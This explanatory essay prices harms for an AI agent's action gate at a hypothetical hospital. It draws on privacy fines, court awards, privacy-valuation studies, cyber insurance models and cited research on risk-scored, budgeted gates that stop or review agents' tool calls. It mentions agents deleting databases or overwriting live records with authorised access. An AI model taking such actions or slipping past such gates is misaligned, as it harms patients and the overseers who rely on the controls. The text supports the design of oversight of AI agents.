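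Many of the factors that determine a fine are unrelated to the victims. CNIL said it considered the Loire hospital's financial capacity and its ignorance of basic security principles. It also considered market position when it fined the data company IQVIA €5 million over health data on tens of millions of people, according to CNIL's *Health data*. A hospital's limited finances, cooperation with investigators or clean record can lower a fine, but they don't reduce the harm to a patient whose diagnosis leaks.

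Fines are also meant to deter, and a deterrent has to allow for offenders who escape punishment. In the standard economic model:

fine = harm ÷ probability of punishment

If careless hospitals each cause $1 million of harm and regulators fine one in ten, the fine must be $10 million for careless hospitals to pay, on average, as much as the harm they cause. On this model, a hospital that used the fine as its estimate of the harm would overstate it tenfold. Real regulators don't follow the formula, and legal maximums hold fines down, so nobody can work out the harm from the fine.

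Some fines don't involve any known exposure. CNIL imposed a €5 million penalty after an alert about how a company stored its customers' passwords, which it had kept in readable form (*Conservation des mots de passe clients en clair*). That is a good reason for a fine, but dividing the amount by the number of people harmed would make no sense.

A leak can also harm people without leading to a fine. CNIL accepts that no organisation can eliminate every risk, and it punishes failure to take suitable precautions. If the hospital's vendor had taken them and an attacker had got in through an unknown flaw, there might have been no infringement and no fine, but the patients would have lost just as much privacy. An exchange rate based on expected fines would price that leak at zero.

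The operator pays the fine, and the state usually keeps it. An expected fine is a reasonable estimate of one cost to the hospital, like the figures insurers collect on average breach costs and claims. If the hospital uses the fine to price the harm to patients, it must not count it again under dollars lost.

Fines are a useful source of prices because they are public, a regulator with legal authority sets them, and anyone can check the division that gives a price per person. A hospital that invented its own price could choose a low one and give no reason. But the regulator sets only the total. CNIL fined one hospital €500,000, and the price of €0.69 per patient comes from dividing that fine, not from a CNIL decision about what a patient's privacy is worth. The total may also be open to challenge. *Coupang's record privacy fine sparks proportionality debate, investment concerns* (Lee, 2026)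 describes an argument in South Korea over whether that fine was proportionate. A price derived from a fine can therefore be easy to check and still be a poor estimate of harm.

### Court awards for exposed data

Compensation is closer than a fine to what the hospital wants to measure, because it is meant to make up for the victim's loss. Article 82 of the GDPR covers material damage, such as stolen money, and non-material damage, such as distress. In the *juris* case (2024), the EU's Court of Justice ruled that national courts must not use the Article 83 criteria for fines to set compensation, because fines are meant to punish. An operator's turnover should therefore not affect the award.

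The EU Court of Justice held in *Österreichische Post* (2023) that victims of a GDPR violation must prove some damage to be compensated, but that the damage need not reach any minimum level of seriousness. Later that year, in a case about an attack on Bulgaria's tax agency, it accepted that a well-founded fear that the data will be misused can count as damage.

The awards are modest. In 2024 Germany's Federal Court of Justice considered a claim by a Facebook user whose data strangers had collected in bulk and published. It held that losing control of the data was itself damage and suggested about €100 in compensation. In *Bindl v Commission* (2025), the EU's General Court applied a parallel law for EU institutions and awarded €400 to a man whose internet address a European Commission website had sent to Meta in the United States. At these rates action B would cost €20,000 to €80,000. Neither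 case involved medical records, for which a court might well award more.

Court awards go only to people who sue and win. If one exposed person in fifty could prove €400 of damage and the rest could prove none, the average would be €8 per record. That would understate the harm, because many people with a genuine grievance never sue, but using €400 for every record would overstate it if most of the people exposed suffered no harm.

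Some American states avoid the problem of proof by setting damages in a statute. California's general privacy law currently allows damages of $107 to $799 per consumer per incident if a business's poor security leads to the theft of certain unencrypted data. That would put action B at $21,400 to $159,800. The court may consider the defendant's wilfulness and wealth when choosing a figure within the range, so these awards share some of the faults of fines.

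A separate California statute covers most medical information, which the general law exempts. Under that statute, patients can each claim $1,000 if a provider negligently releases their records, even if they suffered no damage. Action B would cost $200,000 at that rate. But the courts have interpreted "release" narrowly. After a thief stole a computer holding the records of about four million Sutter Health patients, they sought $1,000 each, or about $4 billion in total. A California appeal court rejected the case in 2014 because the patients hadn't alleged that anyone had looked at the records. A hospital using the $1,000 figure would therefore have to estimate both the chance that a record leaks and the chance that someone then views it.

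Illinois allows the highest damages. Under its Biometric Information Privacy Act, people can claim $1,000 for a negligent violation and $5,000 for an intentional or reckless one. Most cases concern companies that collected fingerprints or face scans without proper consent, so the amounts don't measure the harm of a leak. Pricing each violation separately can also inflate the total. In 2023 the Illinois Supreme Court ruled that the restaurant chain White Castle could be liable each time an employee scanned a finger. White Castle estimated that it could owe more than $17 billion for up to 9,500 employees, or about $1.8 million each. The state changed the law the following year so that each person can recover only once.

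A settlement by another hospital group may be the best guide for action B. In 2023 attackers stole data from Lehigh Valley Health Network and, when it refused to pay a ransom, published nude photographs of cancer patients that staff had taken during treatment. The network agreed in 2024 to pay $65 million to about 134,000 patients and employees. The average is $485 a person, but individual payments ranged from $50 to about $70,000, and the largest went to patients whose photographs had appeared online. A settlement also reflects lawyers' fees and each side's fear of losing at trial. Still, this one involved real medical records and, unlike any fine per person, varied the payments by how badly the leak had hurt each person.

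### What people pay or accept for privacy

Economists could instead price privacy as they price small risks of death, by watching what people give up for it. Acquisti, John and Loewenstein (2013) tried this at a Pittsburgh shopping mall in *What Is Privacy Worth?*. They gave shoppers a gift card for completing a short survey. Some received a $10 card that kept their purchases anonymous and could swap it for a $12 card that linked their purchases to their names. Others received the $12 card and could swap it for the $10 one. Both groups therefore faced the same choice between $2 and privacy, from different starting points.

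Fifty-two percent of the shoppers who started with the anonymous card kept it and turned down the extra $2, while only 10% of those who started with the identified card gave up $2 to become anonymous. When other shoppers started with neither card, 42% chose the anonymous one if the researchers mentioned it first and 27% if they mentioned it second. These choices suggest that the typical shopper valued the same privacy at slightly more than $2 or at less than $2, depending on how the offer was made.

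Surveys that ask for an amount find a wider gap. Winegar and Sunstein (2019), in *How Much Is Data Privacy Worth?*, surveyed about 2,400 Americans. The median respondent would pay $5 a month ($60 a year) to keep their personal data private but would demand $80 a month ($960 a year) to give up that privacy, 16 times as much. The question was hypothetical, however, and concerned continuing access to their data, which is a different kind of loss from a single leak.

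For action B, as for the reminder in action C, the amount people would accept is the more relevant of the two, because the hospital would be risking patients' confidentiality without asking them. The choice between the two amounts changes the price here by a factor of 16. Part of that gap may come from people naming a high figure to protest the idea of selling their data. People also have little basis for judging how much a leak might harm them. They can more easily imagine a stranger seeing a list of their purchases than an employer learning about a psychiatric diagnosis ten years later.

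These experiments can't supply a price for a medical record, since none of the participants had one at stake. They show that the hospital's patients would give very different answers in a survey if asked what they would pay for confidentiality rather than what they would accept to lose it.

### A price for action B

The table prices action B at three rates. The expected loss is 1% of the cost of exposing the whole batch.

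| Price per record | Cost if all 20,000 are exposed | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| $3 | $60,000 | $600 |
| $300 | $6 million | $60,000 |
| $3,000 | $60 million | $600,000 |

The order of the hospital's three proposals depends on the price per record. At $3 a record, action B costs $600, far less than the $60,000 invoice write-off or the $56,800 medication reminder. At $300 it costs $60,000, the same as the write-off and slightly more than the reminder. At $3,000 it costs $600,000, about ten times as much as either.

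Recent fines for large breaches and HIPAA's reduced cap for the least blameworthy violations support a price of $3 per record, and the gift-card experiment loosely supports it too. This price may fairly predict what a regulator would fine a hospital after a very large leak. It is hard to defend as a measure of harm to patients because, with the American value of a statistical life at $14.2 million, it would make one expected death equal to exposing the records of 4.7 million people.

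The evidence for $300 is better. That figure lies within California's statutory range and between the German and EU awards, and it is a little below the average payment in the Lehigh Valley settlement. Legislators and judges chose most of these amounts with little data on harm, so the agreement doesn't come from independent measurements. But they were at least trying to compensate people for lost privacy. The starting fines in the EDPB's hospital example and the $110 from HIPAA's full caps are lower than $300 but many times higher than $3.

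Only the Illinois statute directly covers $3,000, and it concerns a different wrong. California's $1,000 for medical records is much lower. The higher payments at Lehigh Valley suggest that $3,000 could be too low for some patients, but they don't justify applying that figure to every record in a batch of 20,000.

A single price is therefore probably wrong for medical data. The hospital could price an ordinary record at $300 and one that contains, say, psychiatric notes or an HIV result at $3,000. If 500 of the 20,000 patients had such sensitive records, exposing the batch would cost 500 × $3,000 plus 19,500 × $300, or $7.35 million, and the expected loss from action B would be $73,500. Removing those 500 records before sending the batch would lower the expected loss to $58,500.

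## Pricing losses with insurance models

The last column of the hospital's table, dollars lost, needs no exchange rate for action A, because the hospital knows it is writing off $60,000. But if the vendor in action B leaks the records, the hospital will also have to pay for investigators, lawyers and perhaps a call centre for 20,000 worried patients. Row B currently puts those costs at zero. Insurers routinely estimate uncertain costs like these, and some researchers have begun to apply insurers' methods to the actions of AI agents.

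### Frequency, severity and policy terms

The basic insurance model has two parts:

expected loss = frequency × severity

Frequency is how often losses happen in a given period, and severity is the average size of a loss. The cyber insurer Coalition had a claims rate of 1.54% in 2025 and an average claim of $116,000, according to Risk & Insurance's *Cyber Claims Frequency Rises but Severity Falls as Businesses Improve Defensive Posture* (2026). Multiplying the two gives an average loss of about $1,790 per policy per year. An insurer has to charge more than that to cover its expenses and survive bad years.

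Insurers estimate frequency and severity separately because they can move in opposite directions. Coalition's frequency rose by 3% that year while its severity fell by 19%. An agent's frequency of losses depends on the chance that one action goes wrong and the number of actions it takes. A hospital that gives its agent twice as many similar tasks doubles the expected loss, even if the agent's error rate stays the same.

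The insurer rarely pays the whole loss. The deductible is the amount the policyholder pays first, and the limit is the most the insurer will pay. Coinsurance is a share of the remaining loss that the policyholder keeps, and exclusions are causes or kinds of loss for which the insurer pays nothing. For a covered loss S, with deductible D, limit C and coinsurance share ρ:

insurer's payment = (1 − ρ) × min(max(S − D, 0), C)

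Suppose the agent's proposed change to the billing system has a 2% chance of causing a $5 million outage. The hospital's policy has a $100,000 deductible, a $1 million limit and no coinsurance. After the deductible, $4.9 million of the loss remains, but the insurer pays only $1 million of it. The expected claim is 2% of $1 million, or $20,000, while the expected loss is 2% of $5 million, or $100,000.

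The hospital bears the other $80,000, of which $2,000 comes from the deductible and $78,000 from the $3.9 million above the limit. If it couldn't pay and went bankrupt, part of that loss would fall on its suppliers, staff and any patients it owed money. The table uses the same policy and 2% chance but varies the size of the outage.

| Loss if the outage happens | Insurer pays | Expected claim | Expected loss |
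|---|---|---|---|
| $80,000 | $0 | $0 | $1,600 |
| $500,000 | $400,000 | $8,000 | $10,000 |
| $5 million | $1 million | $20,000 | $100,000 |
| $50 million | $1 million | $20,000 | $1 million |

A gate that priced actions by their expected claims would treat the $5 million and $50 million outages as equally bad and an $80,000 outage as free. The hospital therefore needs to use the loss before any deductible or limit, which insurers call the ground-up loss.

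### Rare, very large losses

Severity is difficult to estimate because a few losses are far larger than the rest. Verizon's *2026 Breach Impact Study* examined nearly 70,000 American cyber insurance claims for incidents between 2019 and 2025. About 38,000 of those claims had a recorded loss. The median loss was $83,000, but one in ten exceeded $920,000 and one in forty exceeded $5 million. Verizon chose not to report the average beyond saying that it has seven figures, which makes it at least 12 times the median.

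Verizon prefers medians because a few extreme cases can distort an average. Medians suit a description of a typical breach, but an insurer that collected $83,000 for each claim it expected would take in at most about a twelfth of what it needed. Calculating an expected loss requires the mean, which depends heavily on rare, very large claims. NetDiligence's *Cyber Claims Study 2025 Report* (2025) covers 10,402 claims, including eight that cost more than $100 million each, one of them more than $500 million. Those eight, fewer than one claim in a thousand, account for at least $1.2 billion, or a quarter, of the $4.8 billion total cost.

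Statisticians call such a distribution heavy-tailed. In a simple version, the chance that a loss exceeds x is:

P(loss > x) = (m ÷ x)^α

Here m is the smallest loss in the model, and a lower α means a heavier tail. When α is 1, a loss above $2 million is half as likely as a loss above $1 million. Losses between $1 billion and $2 billion add as much to the mean as losses between $1 million and $2 million, because they are a thousand times as large but a thousand times less likely. Each further doubling of the loss adds the same amount again, so the mean is infinite.

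*Cyber Risk Frequency, Severity and Insurance Viability* (2021) found that cyber losses generally had infinite-mean tails, whatever the industry or type of incident, and warned that this could make them uninsurable. *The Nature of Losses from Cyber-Related Events* (2022) found a mean loss about 160 times the median. Although no real company can lose an infinite amount, one new catastrophe can move the average a long way, so the average of past claims is an unreliable guide to future losses. A policy limit caps what the insurer pays, but someone else still has to bear any loss above it.

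### Why cost per record misleads

The hospital could misprice a breach by multiplying the number of records by an average cost per record, because much of the cost doesn't depend on the number of records. Suppose every breach costs $200,000 for investigators and lawyers, plus $2 per record for letters and phone calls. A breach of 1,000 records then costs $202 a record, and a breach of a million costs $2.20 a record. The average of those two figures is about $102, which is far from either. Dividing the total cost of both breaches by their total number of records gives about $2.40, which would price the small breach at $2,400 when it costs $202,000.

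NetDiligence studied real claims and found that the number of exposed records does not correlate well with the total cost of an incident. At companies with less than $2 billion in revenue, incidents cost about $300,000 on average whether or not they exposed records. Ransomware, for example, can shut down a business without exposing any.

Survey averages are also hard to apply. IBM's 2026 survey put the average cost of a breach at $4.99 million, according to Baker Donelson's *Ten Takeaways from IBM's 2026 Cost of a Data Breach Report*. That is 60 times Verizon's median, partly because it is a mean and probably also because insurance claims include many small incidents. Verizon's study is more useful here because it reports the spread as well as a typical value.

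The hospital can still use its $300 per record to price the harm to patients, since that harm grows with the number of patients. But it should price its own costs per incident. If a leak costs the hospital $1 million on average, the lowest seven-figure amount, a 1% chance of a leak adds $10,000 to row B.

Some of that $10,000 double-counts harm to patients, which the hospital has already priced. HIPAA Journal reported that liability to others, which includes lawsuits and penalties, made up 23% of the healthcare losses in Verizon's data. Removing that share leaves about $7,700, enough to make action B more expensive than the $60,000 write-off when records are priced at $300. The figure is rough because Verizon's average includes ransomware and fraud and leaves out claims on which insurers paid nothing, so an ordinary leak may cost less.

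### Pricing an agent's actions

Breach claims show what incidents cost companies, but a gate like the one in *Insuring Every Action* must price an action before an agent takes it. To calculate that price, Xu and colleagues propose insuring an "episode", which combines a customer, a task and a trace (the log of the agent's tool calls). The customer matters because a command that is harmless in a test system may be ruinous in a bank. In their model, the average value of the assets at risk ranges from $2,000 for a customer who mostly looks things up to $250,000 for one running financial operations.

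The calculation starts by sorting each tool call into a class, such as read, write, message or delete. Fixed rules then score the action on five dimensions: irreversibility, blast radius (here meaning only how much the action touches), uncertainty, timing, and how clearly the logs would show that the agent caused a loss. Irreversibility multiplies a weighted sum of the other four:

action risk = irreversibility × weighted sum of the other scores

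The default irreversibility is 0 for reading, 0.10 for editing a file with a saved history, 0.80 for sending an external message and 1 for permanent deletion. An action that changes nothing therefore gets a risk score of 0, however much data it touches. Leaving out irreversibility made the score much worse at ranking simulated episodes, while leaving out blast radius or uncertainty had less effect.

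The method combines the average action risk with the risk of the worst actions and converts the result into a probability of failure, p. The expected claim is then:

expected claim = p × v × (1 − ρ) × E[min(max(S − D, 0), C)]

Together, the last two factors give the insurer's payment from earlier, averaged over possible losses. The new factor, v, is a discount between 0 and 1 based on how well the logs would support a claim.

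In one of the paper's examples, an agent repairs date-handling code and then runs a migration that overwrites records in a live database. Eight of its ten actions are reads or checks and score zero. The code edit scores 0.081 and the migration 0.621, which together give a 22.1% chance of failure. With $29,200 at stake, the expected loss is $6,453. A charge for tail loss and a small amount for expenses bring the premium to $12,324. The estimated chance of failure stays below 6% until the migration, so a gate set at 15% would stop the agent just before it.

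The researchers tested the pricing on 25,000 simulated episodes. A flat price for each AI product missed the expected loss by $17,700 on average, and the trace-based price missed it by $569. The flat price overcharged low-risk customers by $17,000 to $20,000 an episode and undercharged financial customers by up to $55,000. But the simulation generated each trace from the same hidden probability of failure that determined the loss, so the traces were bound to be informative. On 5,000 real coding runs, the risk score performed much worse. Its AUC was 0.637, meaning it ranked a failed run above a successful one about 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

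In tests on 1,000 real traces of coding agents, better pricing alone did not change the tail loss (the average loss in the worst 5% of cases), because a premium only changes who pays. A simulation then added a review of every episode where the expected saving in claims exceeded the cost of the review. These reviews covered 18.8% of episodes and cut the tail loss by 72%, to about $3,100. Reviewing every deletion, database command and financial action covered more episodes (25.7%) but left a larger tail loss of about $5,000. A gate may therefore do better to choose reviews by expected savings than by a list of dangerous commands.

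Nobody lost money in those coding runs, however. The researchers calculated the losses from their own rules and assumed how much harm a review would prevent. An expert checked 300 of the labels and accepted 295 unchanged, but judged the reasoning behind the loss fully sound in only 53.7% of cases and partly sound in the rest. The researchers warn that their severities come from public incidents because AI agents have no history of closed claims, meaning claims an insurer has settled. They offer the results as evidence about which policies work better than others, and an insurer could not use them as actual rates.

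The method scores reading data as harmless by default, but showing a psychiatric file to the wrong employee can't be undone. Operators can override the default scores, and a hospital should override this one. The researchers also argue that an insurer can't reliably price a general-purpose agent with no fixed tasks or permissions, so the hospital would have to divide its agent's work into narrow roles.

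### What insured losses leave out

Even an accurate expected claim can be a poor measure of harm. Verizon describes its figures as a floor, since they omit uninsured losses and damage to reputation. They also capture little of the harm to outsiders. Liability costs appeared in only 6.4% of claims, while incident response costs appeared in more than 60%. The liability share will probably rise, because lawsuits take years. Still, these claims mostly record the breached organisations' own losses, and they leave out people who are harmed but never sue, such as a patient whose diagnosis leaks.

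People who do sue may find that the policy is too small to pay them. In the NetDiligence data, insurers' payments covered only 32% of total incident costs, with 69% covered at smaller companies and 27% at large ones. By contrast, the insurance broker Willis finds that insurance covers a large majority of cyber losses, according to Insurance Journal's *Doing its Job* (2026). The findings may differ because Willis's clients buy more cover. The method of averaging could also matter, because a few huge losses above policy limits can dominate a total even when insurers pay most ordinary claims nearly in full.

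Some harms never lead to a claim because nobody can trace them to their cause. If a patient died because of the new reminder in action C, the family and doctors might blame the illness rather than the software. The expected claim could then be close to zero, although the hospital has priced the expected deaths at $56,800. Xu and colleagues' discount for weak evidence has the same effect. That makes sense for an insurer, who pays only for provable losses, but in a gate it would make an action cheaper because its victims were hard to identify. A hospital that borrowed the formula should leave out the discount, along with the policy terms.

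Past claims also come from a different kind of event than an agent's error. Crimes caused 98% of the claims from smaller companies in NetDiligence's data. When an agent deletes a database using access its owner gave it, the event is closer to a staff mistake, and insurers have far fewer claims of that kind to learn from.

### Exclusions and new cover for AI agents

Most insurance policies that might pay for an agent's mistake don't mention AI. Insurers call this silent cover, and neither the insurer nor the policyholder knows how far it extends until someone makes a claim. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) argues that most of the risk from agents currently falls under such policies, and that insurers haven't priced it. Several of the paper's contributors work for insurers, and its lead author works for a company that insures AI agents, so they would benefit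 from a larger market. But their account fits what insurers have done since mid-2025.

Some insurers have removed cover for generative AI. In July 2025 the Insurance Services Office, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, published a set of forms that exclude it. The broadest, CG 40 47, excludes claims for bodily injury, property damage and advertising injury arising from generative AI from a general liability policy. According to Rosanes (2026), in *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy*, a marketplace for contractors' insurance had counted 4,078 state-level records of such exclusions by the end of July 2026, 2,369 of them in force. These records are regulatory filings, so they don't show how many customers have the exclusion. A Verisk executive who helped write the forms did not know how many insurers were adopting them, according to Insurance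 Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026).

If the hospital's liability policy included CG 40 47 and a language model had written the new reminder, the insurer could refuse a claim for a patient's death. A malpractice policy might still pay. The expected claim under the liability policy would fall to zero even though the risk to the patients stayed the same.

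Cyber insurers are generally clarifying how their existing wording applies to AI and adding few exclusions, according to Claims Journal's *As AI Agents Go Rogue, Cyber Insurers Are Adapting Their Policies* (2026). QBE, for example, still covers a conventional cyber incident if AI helped to cause it. Coverage is harder to determine when there is no attacker, such as when an agent uses its authorised access to move through a company's systems and exposes private data. If an agent working as designed makes a costly decision, some insurers may not classify that as a cyber event.

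Others sell cover specifically for AI. Munich Re has insured the performance of AI models since 2018. Armilla launched liability cover backed by Lloyd's of London in April 2025, and the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company followed that July. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares 55 AI threats with 26 insurance products and exclusions, including 14 products or add-ons that expressly cover AI. It relies on public descriptions, which may not match what insurers would pay. Harbor, a newer company, plans to monitor a customer's agents, block bad tool calls with a kind of action gate, and insure the remaining risk, according to Insurance Business' *AI exclusions are spreading. Harbor just raised $10 million* (2026).

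Insurers worry most about one model failing many customers at once. Three companies supply the models behind more than 80% of deployments, according to Trout and colleagues. Insurance normally works because separate losses average out over many customers, but losses that hit everyone at once don't. Suppose there is a 1% chance that a faulty model update costs every policyholder $1 million. An insurer with a million customers has the same 1% chance of this loss as one with a hundred, but would owe 10,000 times as much. Xu and colleagues prove the general result and conclude that such losses need limits, reinsurance (insurance for insurers) or government support.

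### Estimates with money behind them

The best reason to use insurers' figures is that insurers lose money when their estimates are wrong. If a price is too low, claims exceed premiums, and if it is too high, customers can go elsewhere. A regulator who sets a fine or a hospital manager who picks a convenient price for a record doesn't face that test. Verizon makes a similar argument for trusting the amounts insurers set aside for unsettled claims, since insurers' solvency often depends on them. Ignoring tail loss would be expensive. In simulations by Xu and colleagues, a rival formula without a proper tail charge collected enough to cover claims and expenses in at most 4.5% of cases. With a large tail charge, premiums were sufficient in 79.8% of cases, though fewer customers were willing to pay them.

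This discipline works only on losses that insurers pay, and it takes time to work. Even for ordinary breaches, the median loss in Verizon's data rose by about 80% between 2019 and 2024, while consumer prices rose by 23%. Agents are changing faster, and Trout and colleagues note that the length of task an agent can complete alone doubles roughly every four months, so an insurer's past claims may come from systems that customers no longer use. They suggest supplementing the claims record with tests of an agent's performance.

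An insurer can also avoid mispricing a risk by refusing to cover it. An exclusion shows only that the insurer didn't want the risk at the usual premium. If an insurer quotes a premium for a narrow, well-defined agent role, the hospital can check its own estimate against the quote. If the hospital expects $5,000 a year in claims and the insurer wants $50,000, the difference may be profit, a charge for rare but very large losses, or a danger the hospital has missed. The hospital should find out which before it lets the agent run.

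## Adding the prices and setting a cap

The hospital now has a price for every harm in its table: $14.2 million for a death, $300 for an ordinary record and face value for money. To turn these prices into a money score and a rule for the gate, it has to:

1. Decide whose losses count.
2. Choose one source of prices for each harm.
3. Remove anything it has counted twice.
4. Decide whether to use average losses, tail losses or a mixture.
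5. Multiply each harm by its price and add the results.
6. Set a cap for each action and another for a longer period.

Only the fifth step is arithmetic, and the other choices can easily change which action looks worst.

### Whose losses count

Writing off $60,000 of invoices costs the hospital $60,000 and saves the patients who owed it the same amount, so an economist who added up everyone's gains and losses would price action A at about zero. A finance director who counted only the hospital's money would rank A as the worst of the three actions, pricing it at $60,000, B at the roughly $10,000 expected cost of dealing with a leak, and C at little more than the expected cost of a lawsuit.

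Neither method suits an action gate. The gate is supposed to measure damage, so one person's gain shouldn't cancel another's loss, and patients' losses should count because patients bear most of the damage from B and C. A workable rule is to count losses to the hospital and to patients and ignore gains. The resulting score doesn't show whether an action is worth taking. The new reminder may help thousands of people take their medicine on time, but C's score would still be $56,800.

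The hospital should also choose its price sources before it sees any proposals, so managers can't pick a price to suit the result they want.

### Counting each loss once

The last two sections produced several prices for the same leak. If the hospital added them all, action B would look like this:

| Price | Expected amount |
|---|---|
| Harm to patients, at $300 a record | $60,000 |
| Compensation, at the Lehigh Valley average of $485 a person | $97,000 |
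| HIPAA penalty, at the full yearly cap | $21,900 |
| The hospital's cost per incident | $10,000 |
| **Total** | **$188,900** |

Most of this total is double counting. Compensation moves the patients' loss to the hospital without creating a second loss, so the hospital should count the harm or the payment, but not both. For the same reason, a hospital that counts the whole loss shouldn't add the insurance premium or the insurer's payment.

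A fine is harder to classify because the hospital has to pay it, but the regulator imposes it largely because of the risk to patients, which the $60,000 already covers. A hospital should include the fine if it wants to know whether a leak could bankrupt it, but not if it wants to measure damage. The incident costs other than lawsuits and penalties come to $7,700. Adding them would bring B to about $67,700 but wouldn't change what the gate would allow at $300 a record, so the example below leaves them out.

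### Average or tail

These prices are averages, so they leave out tail loss. The hospital could add a charge for it, such as 5% of the average loss over the worst 5% of outcomes. Action A, whose loss is certain, would rise only from $60,000 to $63,000. B would rise to $120,000 and C to $113,600, because their losses are concentrated in rare outcomes.

The charge still doesn't account for the shared fault described earlier, in which a bug in the reminder might kill 40 patients at once. Whether the patients' risks are independent or share that cause, all of C's expected loss falls within the worst 1% of outcomes, and the average loss over that 1% is $5.68 million. The two cases differ only further into the tail, where the average loss over the worst 0.01% of outcomes is about $15 million if the risks are independent and $568 million if they share the fault. A hospital that worries about such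 disasters has to look at a very small part of the tail, where it has the least data.

### Two caps for the three proposals

Suppose the hospital uses averages and sets a cap of $75,000 for each action and $150,000 for each day. A and B cost $60,000 each and C costs $56,800, so each passes on its own. Any two fit within the daily cap, but all three cost $176,800, so the gate allows the first two the agent proposes and holds the third until the next day. If the write-off and the data transfer come first, the reminder waits, even if patients need it sooner than the accounts department needs the write-off.

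The price of a record, which changes the ranking, can also change the gate's decision:

| Price per record | Cost of B | Most to least costly | Cap of $75,000 per action | Cap of $150,000 per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $3 | $600 | A, C, B | All pass | All three pass |
| $110 | $22,000 | A, C, B | All pass | All three pass |
| $300 | $60,000 | A and B tied, then C | All pass | Any two pass |
| $485 | $97,000 | B, A, C | B fails | A and C pass |
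| $3,000 | $600,000 | B, A, C | B fails | A and C pass |

B fails the cap per action if a record is priced above $375, and $375 is well within the range of court awards and settlements. C is also close to the cap. It fails if the value of a statistical life is above $18.75 million, and the upper test value the Department of Transportation used in 2015 corresponds to about $19.8 million today.

A cap in dollars also caps expected deaths, and the hospital should work out that number before adopting the cap. If the agent used the whole $150,000 daily cap on risks of death, it could cause about 0.0106 expected deaths a day, or nearly four a year. If it used the whole cap on records, it could expose an expected 500 a day, or 182,500 a year. A manager who approved $150,000 as a reasonable daily limit on losses may not have meant to approve either. A yearly cap far below 365 times the daily one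 would let the hospital tolerate an occasional bad day without accepting one every day.

### The case for one scale

Without a common price, different parts of an organisation can value the same harm very differently, and the mismatch may go unnoticed. Suppose the billing department will spend $100,000 to avoid 0.001 expected deaths, while the pharmacy refuses to spend $10,000 to avoid 0.01. Billing values preventing a death at $100 million or more, and the pharmacy values it at less than $1 million. Moving $10,000 from billing to the pharmacy would prevent about a hundred times as many deaths as it caused.

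Stated prices are also easier to challenge. GiveWell, which recommends charities to donors, publishes the moral weights it uses to compare deaths averted with gains in income. It estimates that distributing malaria nets averts the death of a young child for about $7,000, and it needs the weights to compare that with a programme that raises poor families' incomes. A donor who disagrees with the weights can replace them and see whether the ranking changes.

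The best-known evidence that inconsistent spending leads to more deaths comes from American safety programmes. *Five-hundred life-saving interventions and their cost-effectiveness* (Tengs et al., 1995) collected published cost estimates for 587 measures, from vaccinations to asbestos bans, and converted them to a cost per year of life saved. Some measures saved more money than they cost, and others cost more than $10 billion per year of life saved. The median was $42,000 overall, $19,000 in medicine, $48,000 in injury prevention and $2.8 million in the control of toxic substances.

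Tengs and John Graham, who supervised the research, then took the 185 measures with national data and asked experts how fully each was in use. In a report for the NCPA, a think tank, Tengs estimated that the measures cost $21.4 billion a year and saved 592,000 years of life. Spending the same money on the most cost-effective measures first would have saved 1.23 million years of life, and about 60,000 more lives annually. In an example Tengs gave, moving $45,000 from emission controls at phosphorus plants to sickle cell screening for newborns would save 192 years of life. It would lose about three days, because the controls cost $5.4 million per year of life saved.

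In *Five-Hundred Life-Saving Interventions and Their Misuse in the Debate over Regulatory Reform*, Heinzerling (2002) found a serious problem with the total. Ninety of the 185 measures were environmental rules, and the EPA had put only 11 of them into effect. Tengs had said that the study treated just 20 of the 185 measures as completely unused. At least 59 rules that never took effect must therefore have counted as partly or fully in use, and money that is not being spent cannot be transferred. Tengs answered that companies might have adopted some of the controls without a rule. Heinzerling thought this unlikely for controls that cost millions of dollars per year of life saved.

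Graham had called the 60,000 deaths "statistical murder", and many readers took the phrase as an attack on regulation. Heinzerling calculated from Tengs's thesis that less than 2% of the gain came from moving money between EPA rules, while more than half was in medicine. Tengs (2002), in *A Response to Lisa Heinzerling's Article*, defended the finding that reallocation would save lives. Heinzerling (2002), in *Reply to Dr. Tengs’ Response*, answered that the studies did not support the charge of murder through regulation.

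Heinzerling's criticism makes the figure of 60,000 unreliable, but the basic finding doesn't depend on it. Tengs listed the phosphorus controls as fully in use and reported that a fifth of black newborns went without screening, so the case for moving money from the controls to screening didn't rely on imaginary spending. Tengs and Graham compared years of life with years of life and deliberately avoided putting a dollar value on them. Their work therefore supports using the same value for a death throughout the hospital, but it doesn't show that deaths and exposed records belong on the same scale.

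### A gate that charges for each action

*Insuring Every Action*, by the insurance researcher Hao-Hsuan Chen, describes one of the most complete gates built on a single scale. The gate sorts every tool call into one of seven classes, using fixed rules based on what the call does rather than how the agent describes it. Each class has a safe default that the gate applies if the budget can't cover the action.

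| Class | Example | Safe default |
|---|---|---|
| Read only | Count the rows in a table | Run it, free of charge |
| Additive write | Add a log entry | Run it, free of charge |
| Small payment | Issue a coupon below a set amount | Run it, free of charge |
| Modifying write | Update a row | Show the change without making it |
| Destructive | Delete a table | Record the proposal in a log |
| Large payment | Issue a refund above a set amount | Draft it for a person to approve |
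| External commitment | Email a customer | Pause and pass it to a person |

When an agent proposes an action in one of the last four classes, the gate estimates how much more money the action could lose than its safe default would, and adds a safety margin to get the action's reserve. If the reserve fits within the remaining budget, the gate deducts it and issues a token for that action alone. The software that carries out the action checks the token against the current state of the system, and if the state has changed, the gate must recalculate the price. The agent never holds the database password, so it can't act without a token.

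remaining budget = starting budget − reserves of all approved actions

The gate doesn't refund a reserve when an action turns out to be harmless, and this allows a guarantee on total losses. If each reserve covers its action's loss with probability at least 1 − α<sub>s</sub>, and the α<sub>s</sub> add up to no more than α, then total losses stay within total reserves with probability at least 1 − α. For 100 actions and an overall failure chance of 5%, split equally, each reserve can be too small at most 0.05% of the time, which is a demanding standard for estimates of rare losses. Chen proved that the guarantee holds if the reserves meet this standard, but left testing directly on new data whether they do for later work.

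In the main experiment, three language models worked on four database tasks. Chen recorded 30 attempts by each model at each task and replayed all 360 through the gate with different budgets. The budgets are in the gate's reserve units, which are deliberately much larger than the average losses.

| Budget | Average loss | Runs that executed a destructive action |
|---|---|---|
| 5,250 | $0 | 0% |
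| 5,750 | $153 | 0% |
| 6,250 | $227 | 0% |
| 6,500 | $947 | 53.3% |
| 8,000 | $948 | 53.3% |

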